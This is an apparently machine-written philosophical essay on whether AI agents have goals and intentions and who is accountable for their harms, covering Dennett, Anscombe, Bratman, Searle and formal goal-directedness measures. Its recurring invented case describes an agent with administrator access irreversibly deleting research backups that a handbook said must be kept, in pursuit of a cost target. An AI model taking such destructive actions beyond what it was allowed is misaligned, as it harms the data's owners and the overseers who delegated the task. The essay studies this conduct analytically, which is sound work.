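# Tests for Intentional Agency in AI Systems, and Whether Autonomy and Goal-Directedness Can Ground Accountability

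## Agency, intention and accountability as separate questions

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps. In current products, it is a language model joined to tools, memory and a control loop. Companies use these agents to write software, order stock, answer customers and manage servers, and some now work for days with little human review. When one causes damage, people ask what philosophers and lawyers have long asked about human beings, which is whether it acted on purpose and, if so, what follows for blame, punishment or repair.

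That way of putting it runs together four questions:

1. Is the system an agent at all?
2. Does it pursue a given goal?
3. Did it intend this particular outcome?
4. Who must answer for the outcome?

A sentence such as "the agent decided to wipe the database" settles very little, though it seems to settle all four. It is useful to say that a chess program pursues the capture of a queen, but nobody would hold the program accountable for anything. Conversely, a firm whose simple clean-up script erases a customer's records may owe that customer money, even though the script chose nothing and nobody meant any harm.

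Part of the confusion between agency and intention comes from the verbs used to describe AI systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, uses words like "pursue" and "choose" but states that they are shorthand for computational processes and do not attribute human-like intentionality. It seems right to read such words as descriptions of behaviour until some test gives a reason to read more into them.

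### Autonomy and goal-directedness

Autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without human direction at each step. Goal-directedness is the degree to which its behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. Some definitions combine the two. NASA defines autonomy as the ability "to achieve goals while operating independently of external control", a definition that *LLMSat* (2024) adopts in designing an agent for spacecraft. Under this definition, a system without a goal could not count as autonomous.

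A random walker shows why it helps to separate autonomy from goal-directedness. The walker is a program that moves one step north, south, east or west at each tick, with equal chances. Nobody directs it, so it has autonomy. After 100 steps it will typically be about ten steps from where it began, in no particular direction, and it has no goal because no outcome explains the path it took.

A target-seeking torpedo is goal-directed but has little autonomy. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) contrasts it with a roulette wheel, which its makers design for purposelessness, and a clock, which runs in good order but towards no final condition. The paper counts the torpedo as purposeful because it uses negative feedback, registering its error relative to the target and correcting its course, so that it turns when the target ship turns. But somebody else chose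 the ship, and the error signal determines each movement of the rudder, so the torpedo itself selects almost nothing.

The missile is harder to classify. It scores low on selecting actions but quite high on carrying them out alone, since no human steers it after launch. How autonomous it is depends on which of these a definition emphasizes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, emphasize the absence of outside direction. They adapt the scale engineers use for self-driving cars into six levels, from a system that can act only as its principal (the person it works for) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. A missile that needs no guidance after launch would probably rank fairly high.

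An older sense of "autonomy" ranks systems differently. According to the review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), many authors follow Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that measure, the walker and the missile have almost no autonomy. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung combines the two senses: a system has minimal autonomy if it can start its own behaviour, which a chatbot waiting for a prompt cannot do, and high autonomy if its behaviour also owes more to learning than to what its designer built in.

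Theorists of biological agency define autonomy more strictly. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) reserves the term for systems that keep regenerating the constraints that hold them together, as a living cell does. A program on rented servers does not do this. For accountability, the plain sense of autonomy, acting without step-by-step human direction, seems the most useful because it shows where a person could have intervened. The learning sense matters when the dispute is about what a designer could have foreseen.

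Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. In Dung's minimal sense, a system has a goal if it seeks some state across many situations and maintains it against disturbance, so that ascribing the goal to the system helps an observer predict its behavior. This follows Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A pocket calculator has no goal in this sense because it doesn't seek any state. The stronger sense requires the system to represent how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to use both in its computations.

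Suppose action A brings an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.6, and action B brings one worth 7 for certain. A goal-directed controller compares A's expected value of 6 with B's 7 and chooses B. If the value of B's outcome falls to 3, the controller switches to A once it registers the change. A habitual controller stores a learned score for each action but no representation of the outcome, so it keeps choosing B until bad results gradually lower B's score.

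Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an entity with no goal is not an agent, which would exclude the random walker. On that view, any agent has some goal, and the remaining question is which one.

### How a language model agent works

The central component is a language model, a network that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. By itself, it produces only text. At any given moment, it can take into account only what is in its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens (word fragments) that the model receives when it generates output. Developers and users put their instructions in this context.

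The rest is ordinary software. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides it into a session, which is a running log of everything that has happened; a harness, which is the loop that calls the model and passes on its requests; and a sandbox, where code runs and files change. In one turn of the loop, the harness sends the model its instructions and part of the log. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as one that lists a firm's storage volumes. If it does, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the log and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool request or the harness reaches a limit. Memory usually means files that the agent writes and reads back later.

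The thing that acts is therefore the whole system, not the model alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and setting. For most purposes here, a model that can only recommend deleting a file is a different system from the same model with an administrator's password.

A long-horizon agent runs this same loop for hours or days. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes one that restocks a factory. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, then waits three weeks for the goods. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such agents are inactive most of the time. An event or a timer activates them, and they work, save a record and stop again.

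Longer runs first change how people supervise an agent. An agent that took one action a minute for two weeks would take about 20,000 actions, and a supervisor who gave each ten seconds would need 56 hours. Usage data show the effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. These data cover only one company's products and end in early 2026, when even the longest stretches of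 unattended work (the 99.9th percentile) lasted around 45 minutes, so applying them to agents that run for days requires extrapolation.

The model's memory also changes during a long task. When the task overflows the context, the harness must summarise or drop earlier material. Anthropic's engineers call these decisions irreversible and admit that it is hard to know which tokens will matter later. A restriction given to the model on the first day may therefore be missing from its context on the ninth, even if it is still in the log.

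An agent can also have goals that nobody gave it. It breaks a large task into subgoals, and the instructions rarely specify which ones. At the top of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity, a system generates its own goal structures and interprets underspecified objectives. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), an open-source harness, partly does this. Its agent keeps generating thoughts between requests and has no checklist unless it writes one. Most commercial agents stay closer to their instructions, and people can redirect them during a task, which OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends.

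### Two accounts of intention

Intention here means commitment to an act or outcome, either as one's end or as a means to that end. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Some writers on AI use the word for behaviour that looks intended, and Dung uses it for the capacity to act for reasons.

The modern debate starts with the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which distinguished three uses of the idea: an intention for the future, an intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. Her test for intentional action is whether the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the person replies "I didn't know I was doing that".

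Whether an act is intentional depends on how one describes it. Suppose a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, fills a house's water tank and, because the water is poisoned, poisons the household. These are four descriptions of the same behaviour, and he may be acting intentionally under only some of them. Donald Davidson later used this idea to define an action as something an agent does that was "intentional under some description" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

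Anscombe also compared a shopper's list with a list that a detective makes while following the shopper. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the list and the basket don't match, the shopper corrects the basket, while the detective corrects the list. The comparison also applies to agents that write down their reasons. A plan that guides the next tool call resembles the shopper's list, but an explanation that a model produces afterwards by reading its own log may only resemble the detective's.

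The American philosopher Michael Bratman wrote "We are planning creatures" in *Two Faces of Intention* and took intentions to be the building blocks of plans. On his view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an intention commits the agent in a way that even the strongest desire does not. The agent tends to keep the intention without reconsidering it and reasons from it about how to carry it out. Plans begin incomplete, and the agent fills them in as circumstances change. A rational agent's intentions should be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, and an agent who intends an end and believes a certain step is necessary for it should also intend that step.

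Bratman's account is easier to apply to a machine than Anscombe's, because it describes a role that a state plays, and one can look for a state that plays it. Anscombe's account requires the agent to know what it is doing and why, and it is far from clear what would count as such knowledge in a language model. Dung sets a standard close to Anscombe's, on which acting for reasons requires both beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them.

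The poisoned water example also separates doing something intentionally from intending its result. If the man is only paid to pump, learns about the poison and carries on, then according to the encyclopedia he poisons the household intentionally, but he does not intend or desire their deaths, which are neither his end nor his means. Ordinary speech blurs this difference, while criminal law handles it by grading fault, from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness.

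### Accountability and liability

Accountability means having to explain a harm, answer for it and bear its consequences. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of praise or blame for an act. Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. For example, an employer may owe damages for a delivery driver's accident even if it made no mistakes in hiring, training or supervising the driver. Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap, where no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility for a harm.

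In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another, the principal. Calling software an agent does not create this legal relationship, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the rules that govern it, on scope of authority, loyalty and delegation, offer a useful framework for analysing AI agents.

### An invented case: the cloud bill

Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a month for cloud computing. An engineer gives an AI agent administrator access, tells it to cut the bill by 30% within two weeks, and turns to other work. Over eight days the agent saves $22,000 a month by shutting down idle servers and moving databases to smaller machines. On day nine it adds a line to its notes about removing storage that nobody has read for 90 days. It then finds a set of backups that costs $9,000 a month and deletes it, bringing the saving to $31,000 a month. On day twelve the research team, which owned the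 backups, tries to restore a damaged dataset and cannot. A page in the firm's handbook said that these backups must be kept. The agent had opened that page on day two, and its harness has since condensed that day's log into a summary.

Whether the system is an agent depends on whether it or the engineer chose what to delete. The engineer never mentioned backups. If the engineer had written a script to delete anything unread for 90 days, it would have deleted the same files, but the choice would have been the engineer's. An assessment must also specify whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with its harness, notes and password.

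Answering the question about goals requires a candidate goal. The obvious one is "cut the bill by 30%", but the agent's behavior over the first nine days fits other goals about as well, such as making the bill as small as possible. These two goals diverge from day ten, because only an agent pursuing the 30% cut has reason to stop at $31,000.

On day nine, the agent ran a deletion command that freed some storage, lowered the bill and destroyed the research team's only copies. The question of intention is under which of these descriptions, if any, it acted intentionally. The loss might have been a means, a side effect the agent foresaw, or something no longer in its context. The answer also depends on whether the line in its notes worked as a plan in Bratman's sense or was merely text that came before the command.

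The candidates for accountability are mostly people and companies: the engineer, whoever approved administrator access, the research team that kept a single copy, the firm, the seller of the agent, and the developer of the model. Some would add the agent itself. Deciding among them requires facts beyond the agent's behaviour on day nine, such as what the contracts promised, who could have noticed the plan in time, and who can pay for the lost data.

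## The intentional stance and the objections to it

Most tests for whether an AI system has a goal derive from Dennett's intentional stance, and treat the stance's success in predicting the system's behavior as evidence of a goal. Dennett first developed the stance using the example of a chess computer.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three stances an opponent can take to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent taking the physical stance would trace electrical energy through the circuits until the machine printed a move. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to track. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

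From the design stance, the opponent ignores the physics, assumes that each part works as designed, and predicts the program's moves by following its instructions. The prediction fails only if something malfunctions. By 1971, though, the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

A player who takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer predicts its moves by first treating it as rational. Suppose the player leaves a knight where the computer could take it, but taking it would lose the computer a rook four moves later. The player works out what beliefs the computer ought to have, given its situation: where the pieces stand, what the rules are, and that taking the knight leads to the loss of a rook. The player then works out what desires it ought to have, given its purpose, which are to win and to keep its stronger pieces along the way. Chess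 players usually value a knight at three pawns and a rook at five, so the exchange would lose the computer the equivalent of two pawns. The player therefore predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone, because a rational player with these beliefs and desires would do so.

If the computer takes the knight anyway, the opponent can still keep the intentional stance. Dennett observes that people revise their view of what the system knew or how it weighed its goals before they doubt its rationality. The program may search only three moves ahead, in which case it had no belief about the rook. The opponent can then predict that the program will fall for other four-move traps, so the revision isn't merely an excuse.

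The intentional stance rarely narrows the options to one move, but Dennett estimates that it usually eliminates about 90% of the legal ones. With 30 legal moves, that would leave three and raise the chance of a correct guess from one in 30 to one in three.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tells the observer to attribute to a system belief in all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. People apply this rule strictly to each other. They don't believe someone who watched a gun being loaded and later claims not to have known it was loaded. The cloud-bill agent of the previous section deleted backups that a handbook page protected. It had opened that page on day two, so by the same rule it believed on day nine that the firm had to keep the backups. But Dennett admits that the rule attributes somewhat too much, because people forget. The agent may also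 have lost the information, since its harness had replaced the day-two log with a summary. Anyone applying the stance to the agent should read that summary before assigning the belief.

### From good predictions to real beliefs

In 1971 Dennett declined to say that a chess computer really had beliefs. He argued that the predictions are the same whether one speaks of its beliefs or its stored information. Ten years later, *True Believers* went much further, holding that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to being one.

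This seems to count too many things as having beliefs and desires. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture hall, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and this correctly predicts that it will stay there. He excludes the lectern because the description adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

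The intentional stance also seems to make belief relative to the observer. Dennett credits Robert Nozick with the objection that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs, so humans would be believers only to observers less clever than Martians. Dennett replies that Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors could predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone, but would not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. He concludes that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

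Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more precise with a test from information theory. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in ten rows of 90, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a computer has flipped 1% of the dots at random, a sender can transmit the rule plus a list of about nine exceptions. Each exception takes ten bits to locate, so the list takes about 90 bits. At 25% noise, such a list would be longer than the picture, but the best possible code still averages about 730 bits. At 50% noise, no code saves anything. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, even if people's tastes lead them to look for other patterns and no one finds that description.

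His second example shows that the intentional stance is useful even when we know the physics completely. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. A configuration of about ten trillion cells can contain a general-purpose computer that plays chess. An observer who recognises this can guess the next move by thinking about chess. The guess might be wrong, but it takes far less work than updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Later writers have turned this trade-off between accuracy and work into formal measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour, and Christian List makes a related argument about free will.

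Dennett accepts, as a drawback of the criterion, that there may be several useful ways to divide the same data into pattern and noise. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behavior well over the years, and each dismisses some mistaken predictions as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if she does, this need not show that Brown had the better account of her beliefs, because Jones may have done better on other occasions, and there may be no deeper fact that decides between them.

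The intentional stance may not be enough to settle accountability for a single act. Suppose one reading of the cloud-bill agent is that it cuts costs but tries to protect data that people need, and another is that it cuts costs regardless. Both might predict its behavior equally well over a hundred jobs, but the loss of the backups would be a lapse under the first reading and typical under the second. An inquiry into the loss would need design-level evidence, such as the log and the notes.

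### The thermostat and the lookup table

A thermostat is about the simplest thing to which anyone would apply the intentional stance. One can predict its behavior by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Critics take this to show that the stance is absurd, since an engineer can explain the device completely without mentioning beliefs or desires.

Dennett accepts the thermostat as a very degenerate case of belief and uses it to explain what richer cases have. Its "belief" hardly concerns heat, because the same mechanism, attached to other sensors and switches, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose engineers give it a camera that can recognise shivering people, some geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition gives its internal states a larger role and makes the device harder to move to another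 job without reorganising it. Eventually it would work in practically no other setting, and people would say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett finds no single point in this process at which real belief begins. That seems a reasonable reply, but it means that saying a system has beliefs conveys very little without saying how rich they are.

The philosopher Ned Block constructed a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in which programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. From outside, it converses as well as a person, so the intentional stance predicts its behavior as well as it predicts a person's. But the machine only looks things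 up. Block concludes that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that the intelligence on display is the programmers'.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table. If a user could choose among 1,000 sensible sentences at each turn, the table would need 10<sup>60</sup> entries for a conversation of 20 turns, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett argues more generally in *True Believers* that small increases in what a system must handle tend to multiply its internal complexity, so anything that copes as flexibly as a person must represent the world in a compact and productive way. Predictive success therefore tightly limits what a system's internal structure could be.

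This answers the practical worry better than the philosophical one. Block was arguing about what is possible in principle, and if his machine existed, Dennett's criterion would apparently count it as a believer. One might conclude that the right internal organisation is what matters, and that behaviour is only very good evidence of it.

Language models, at least, do not work like Block's machine, which looks up every answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> sequences of ten tokens. Even if only one in 10<sup>20</sup> made sense, there would be 10<sup>30</sup> left, far more than a model with a trillion parameters could store answers for. But models do memorise some passages, so a single impressive answer could still come from something close to lookup.

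### Searle and borrowed meaning

John Searle's objection is about meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces sensible answers without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who write and read them.

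Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes internal from external intentionality, where intentionality means being about something. A map's intentionality is external, since the map is about a city only because people made it so. On this view, the intentional stance detects only external intentionality, while action in the traditional philosophical sense requires beliefs and desires that arise within the system. Longin concludes that no existing AI system acts in that sense, though all of them meet a looser definition of agency that also covers living cells.

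Dennett replies by returning to the thermostat. Its state is about one particular boiler because wires connect it to that boiler, and he sees nothing else the state could be about. He thinks a person's belief that the boiler is on is likewise about the boiler in their own cellar because of their actual connection to it. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he added that if a machine's meanings are borrowed from its designer's purposes, then human meanings are borrowed too, from natural selection. Searle's supporters can answer that natural selection has no purposes, so human meanings cannot be borrowed from it. An experiment is unlikely to settle this, because both sides agree about everything the man in the room would do.

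Language models have revived the dispute in a more specific form. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions that models cannot plausibly have. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes the middle position that a model's sentences can be true or false but its names refer only derivatively. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how even newly generated text could inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. But they also find that the library view has difficulty explaining cases where a model coins a new name for a new thing, because there is no earlier human use from which the name could inherit its reference. One possible response is to attribute intentions to the model itself.

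Much of this matters less once the system has tools. When the cloud-bill agent ran a deletion command, the operating system determined which files the command referred to, and the files were deleted whether or not the agent understood the word "backup". The agent's tools connected it to those files as wiring connects Dennett's thermostat to a boiler. Searle's objection still bears on whether the agent understood what it was destroying, which is closer to the question of blame.

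### What moral personhood requires

None of this was meant to show that a chess computer could be at fault. Dennett had already remarked in 1971 that people treat such machines as intentional systems regardless of whether the machines belong to the community of moral agents. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), supplied the argument, in the form of six conditions that a being must meet before anyone can hold it morally accountable:

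1. It is rational.
2. Others can ascribe beliefs, desires and similar states to it.
3. Others take a certain stance towards it.
4. It can reciprocate that stance.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which Dennett interprets as a kind of self-consciousness.

An intentional system is rational, has beliefs ascribed to it, and is something we take the intentional stance towards. The chess computer meets these three conditions but no further ones. A potted ivy that grows around a corner towards the light also meets them, within narrow limits.

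Reciprocity requires beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others. Dennett discusses a dog that wanted its owner's chair, scratched at the front door as if to go out, and ran back to the chair when the owner got up. The dog may have meant to deceive him, but a more modest explanation is that it had learned that scratching makes him stand up, which requires no beliefs about his mind. Communication requires still more, because on Paul Grice's analysis, which Dennett adopts, a speaker intends the audience to respond partly because it recognises that the speaker intends this response.

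Dennett ties responsibility to self-consciousness. Following Anscombe, he holds that people are responsible for an action only if they were aware of it under the relevant description, because only then can they say what they were doing and why. This matters because people who can give reasons can also listen to them, and others can argue them out of a course of action. Dennett adds Harry Frankfurt's requirement that people be able to want different desires from the ones they have, and to try to change themselves accordingly. People can also be responsible for things they should have noticed but didn't, though only when those things were foreseeable consequences of actions they were aware of.

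A language model agent gets further up this list than the computers of 1976. A user who gives an agent a vague request seems to rely on it to do something like recognise the user's intentions, whereas Dennett could then point out that a programmer sending instructions in Fortran does not rely on the machine for this. Agents also often drop a plan when someone gives them a reason to. It is much less clear that they have the privileged position from which people explain their own actions. If the cloud-bill agent answers "Why did you delete the backups?" by rereading its log, it offers nothing that the engineer couldn't learn from the same log. Dennett remarks that in such cases there would be no special reason to ask.

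He also does not call the six conditions sufficient, because he thinks personhood is an ideal that humans only approximate and that any threshold for it would be arbitrary. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that people can treat artificial systems as intentional agents without attributing moral responsibility to them, as they already do with infants and complex animals.

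### What does a chatbot want?

Philosophers call the general approach interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). The method requires comparing candidate desires by their predictions. The hypothesis that a model wants to predict the next word works fairly well just after its first training on large amounts of text, and Dung takes next-word prediction to be the model's goal at that stage. The hypothesis works badly for a finished assistant, because it doesn't indicate which words will come next unless one already knows what kind of text the model is continuing. The hypothesis that the assistant wants to help the user, within certain rules, works better. It predicts that the assistant will supply a recipe when asked and refuse to explain how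 to make a nerve agent.

Some philosophers sympathetic to machine minds consider more than behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, but find the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

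The role-play view questions whether a chatbot has stable goals. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, and that the model behind it could have played many others. In their example, the game of Twenty Questions, an honest human player thinks of an object at the start. A chatbot says it has done so, answers the questions, and then names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. If goals work in the same way, asking what the model wants is like asking what an actor wants while he is playing Macbeth. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) takes a related view from the user's side, treating conversation with a chatbot as a form of make-believe.

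An interpretationist can accept nearly all of this and still attribute the goals to the character, if the character is predictable enough. One could check by restarting the cloud-bill agent 100 times from its log on day nine. If it deletes the backups in 95 runs, then "it is set on cutting costs" describes something stable. If it deletes them in 40, asks the engineer in 35 and leaves them alone in 25, the goal may belong to a single run rather than to the system. Agents that keep notes are probably more stable than chatbots because a written plan shapes every later step, much as the chatbot could no longer switch objects once it had written down its choice. Shanahan and his co-authors recognised that a system that only plays the part of someone fighting for survival can still do real harm if it has the means.

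Dung profiles a system by scoring it on five dimensions, rather than giving a single verdict on whether it is an agent. The last column below shows how the dimensions apply to the invented cloud-bill agent.

| Dimension | What it measures | Chatbot without tools | Cloud-bill agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some state across many situations | Minimal | Clear: it cuts costs in several different ways |
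| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour; relying on learning | None without a prompt | Works for days after one instruction |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | None: someone must act on its text | High within the firm's servers |
| Planning | Making choices that depend on each other over time | Mostly confined to one conversation | Up to two weeks, with the help of notes |
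| Intentionality | Acting for reasons: having beliefs and being able to reflect on reasons | Open | Open |

Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The cloud-bill agent meets that standard when compared with the chatbot if the two tie on intentionality. Its tools, notes and password make it far more capable of destroying someone's data, but they give no reason to raise its score for acting on reasons, the dimension closest to what Dennett required for responsibility. Dung leaves moral agency out of the profile, arguing that agency in general does not require the ability to act for moral reasons.

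## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett held that a system has goals if attributing goals to it predicts its behaviour well, but he gave no procedure for calculating how well a given goal predicts a system's behaviour. Two main approaches have since tried to supply one. The first compares the goal's predictions with those of a mechanical description of the same behaviour, and the second compares them with chance.

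### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs ("if the room is colder than the setting, start heating"), or as an agent, which optimises a function, such as keeping the room close to the setting. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple, so neither is clearly better. For a falling stone, the device description is better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the agent description is better. The network can play well without searching ahead, so it merely reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

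An observer who gives the two descriptions even odds at the start can then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and D is their probability if it is a device, averaged over all the devices the observer considers. To allow for mistakes, each agent is modelled as taking one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over different values of ε.

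Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves in four directions through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon. A device chose its move from its previous move and what was in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion deterministic devices. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of its path was about 12 in a million under the agent description (A) and about 13 in a billion under the device description (D). That ratio of about 940 gives a 99.9% probability that the triangle was an agent.

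The table gives minus the natural logarithm of D and A for each path, in units called nats. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in D or A.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps (the shortest route takes 36) | 83.5 | 72.0 |
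| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The detour to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta one, presumably because it lasted longer and still ended somewhere hard to reach. The probabilities can be misleading on their own. The random path comes out as 92% likely to be a device, even though both descriptions predict it badly and the device description does only slightly better.

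The path with a change of direction worries me... more than the others, because the verdict depends on what the observer allows.

The agent description's figure is 30.3 if agents may switch goals midway. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the figure rises to 92.1 and the device description is clearly better, even though the triangle made the same moves. A language model agent that moves from one subgoal to another could likewise be classed as an agent or a device, depending on whether the test allows goals to change.

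The choice of devices matters too. An observer could count every computer program as a device and give shorter programs more weight. But a program can also contain a goal and a method for pursuing it, so the devices would then include every agent, with a fixed amount of extra length. That extra length would limit how much better the agent description could ever score. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for computing time, but they note that everything may then look like an agent, and propose a penalty for agents to compensate. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

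In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, and whether its outputs are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. This method does not compare predictions, but it requires a usable description of how the internal states change, which is hard to get for a large language model.

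### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is calculated from a policy, which is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score for how good it is for a candidate goal.

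In one example, a mouse has a block of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. Many policies may achieve the same average utility, so for each achievable level the method picks the one with the highest entropy (the most random one). This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its average utility. In a single decision, the chosen policy gives each action a probability proportional to e<sup>βu</sup>, where u is the action's expected utility and β measures rationality. At β = 0 both actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy increasingly favours the better one.

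Each of these policies then serves as a predictor of what the mouse actually does, and its score is:

average of [ln q − ln(1/n)]

Here q is the probability the predictor gave to the action the mouse took, n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the mouse's behaviour. MEG is the score of the best predictor. With several decisions, one adds the terms for all of them before choosing the best predictor.

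If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor gives that move a probability of q = 1, so ln q = 0. A coin flip gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The score is the difference, ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average of ln q is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

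| Chance of going to the cheese | Expected utility | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that is right four times out of five scores 0.19 because MEG measures evidence, and one such choice favours the goal over chance by a factor of only about 1.2. Ten such choices add up to 1.9 nats, a factor of about seven.

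The bottom rows show that a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out, reasoning that the score measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and that consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently finding it. They suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random, but use the unsigned version for simplicity. Anyone who reports a MEG score for a goal such as "keep customer data safe" should therefore report the sign as well.

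When the utility function is unknown, the method searches a set of candidates and takes the highest score. The set can include every utility function over a chosen variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. In this example there are effectively three, because the mouse can want the cheese, want to avoid it or not care. In larger problems a neural network represents the candidates, and the search may miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

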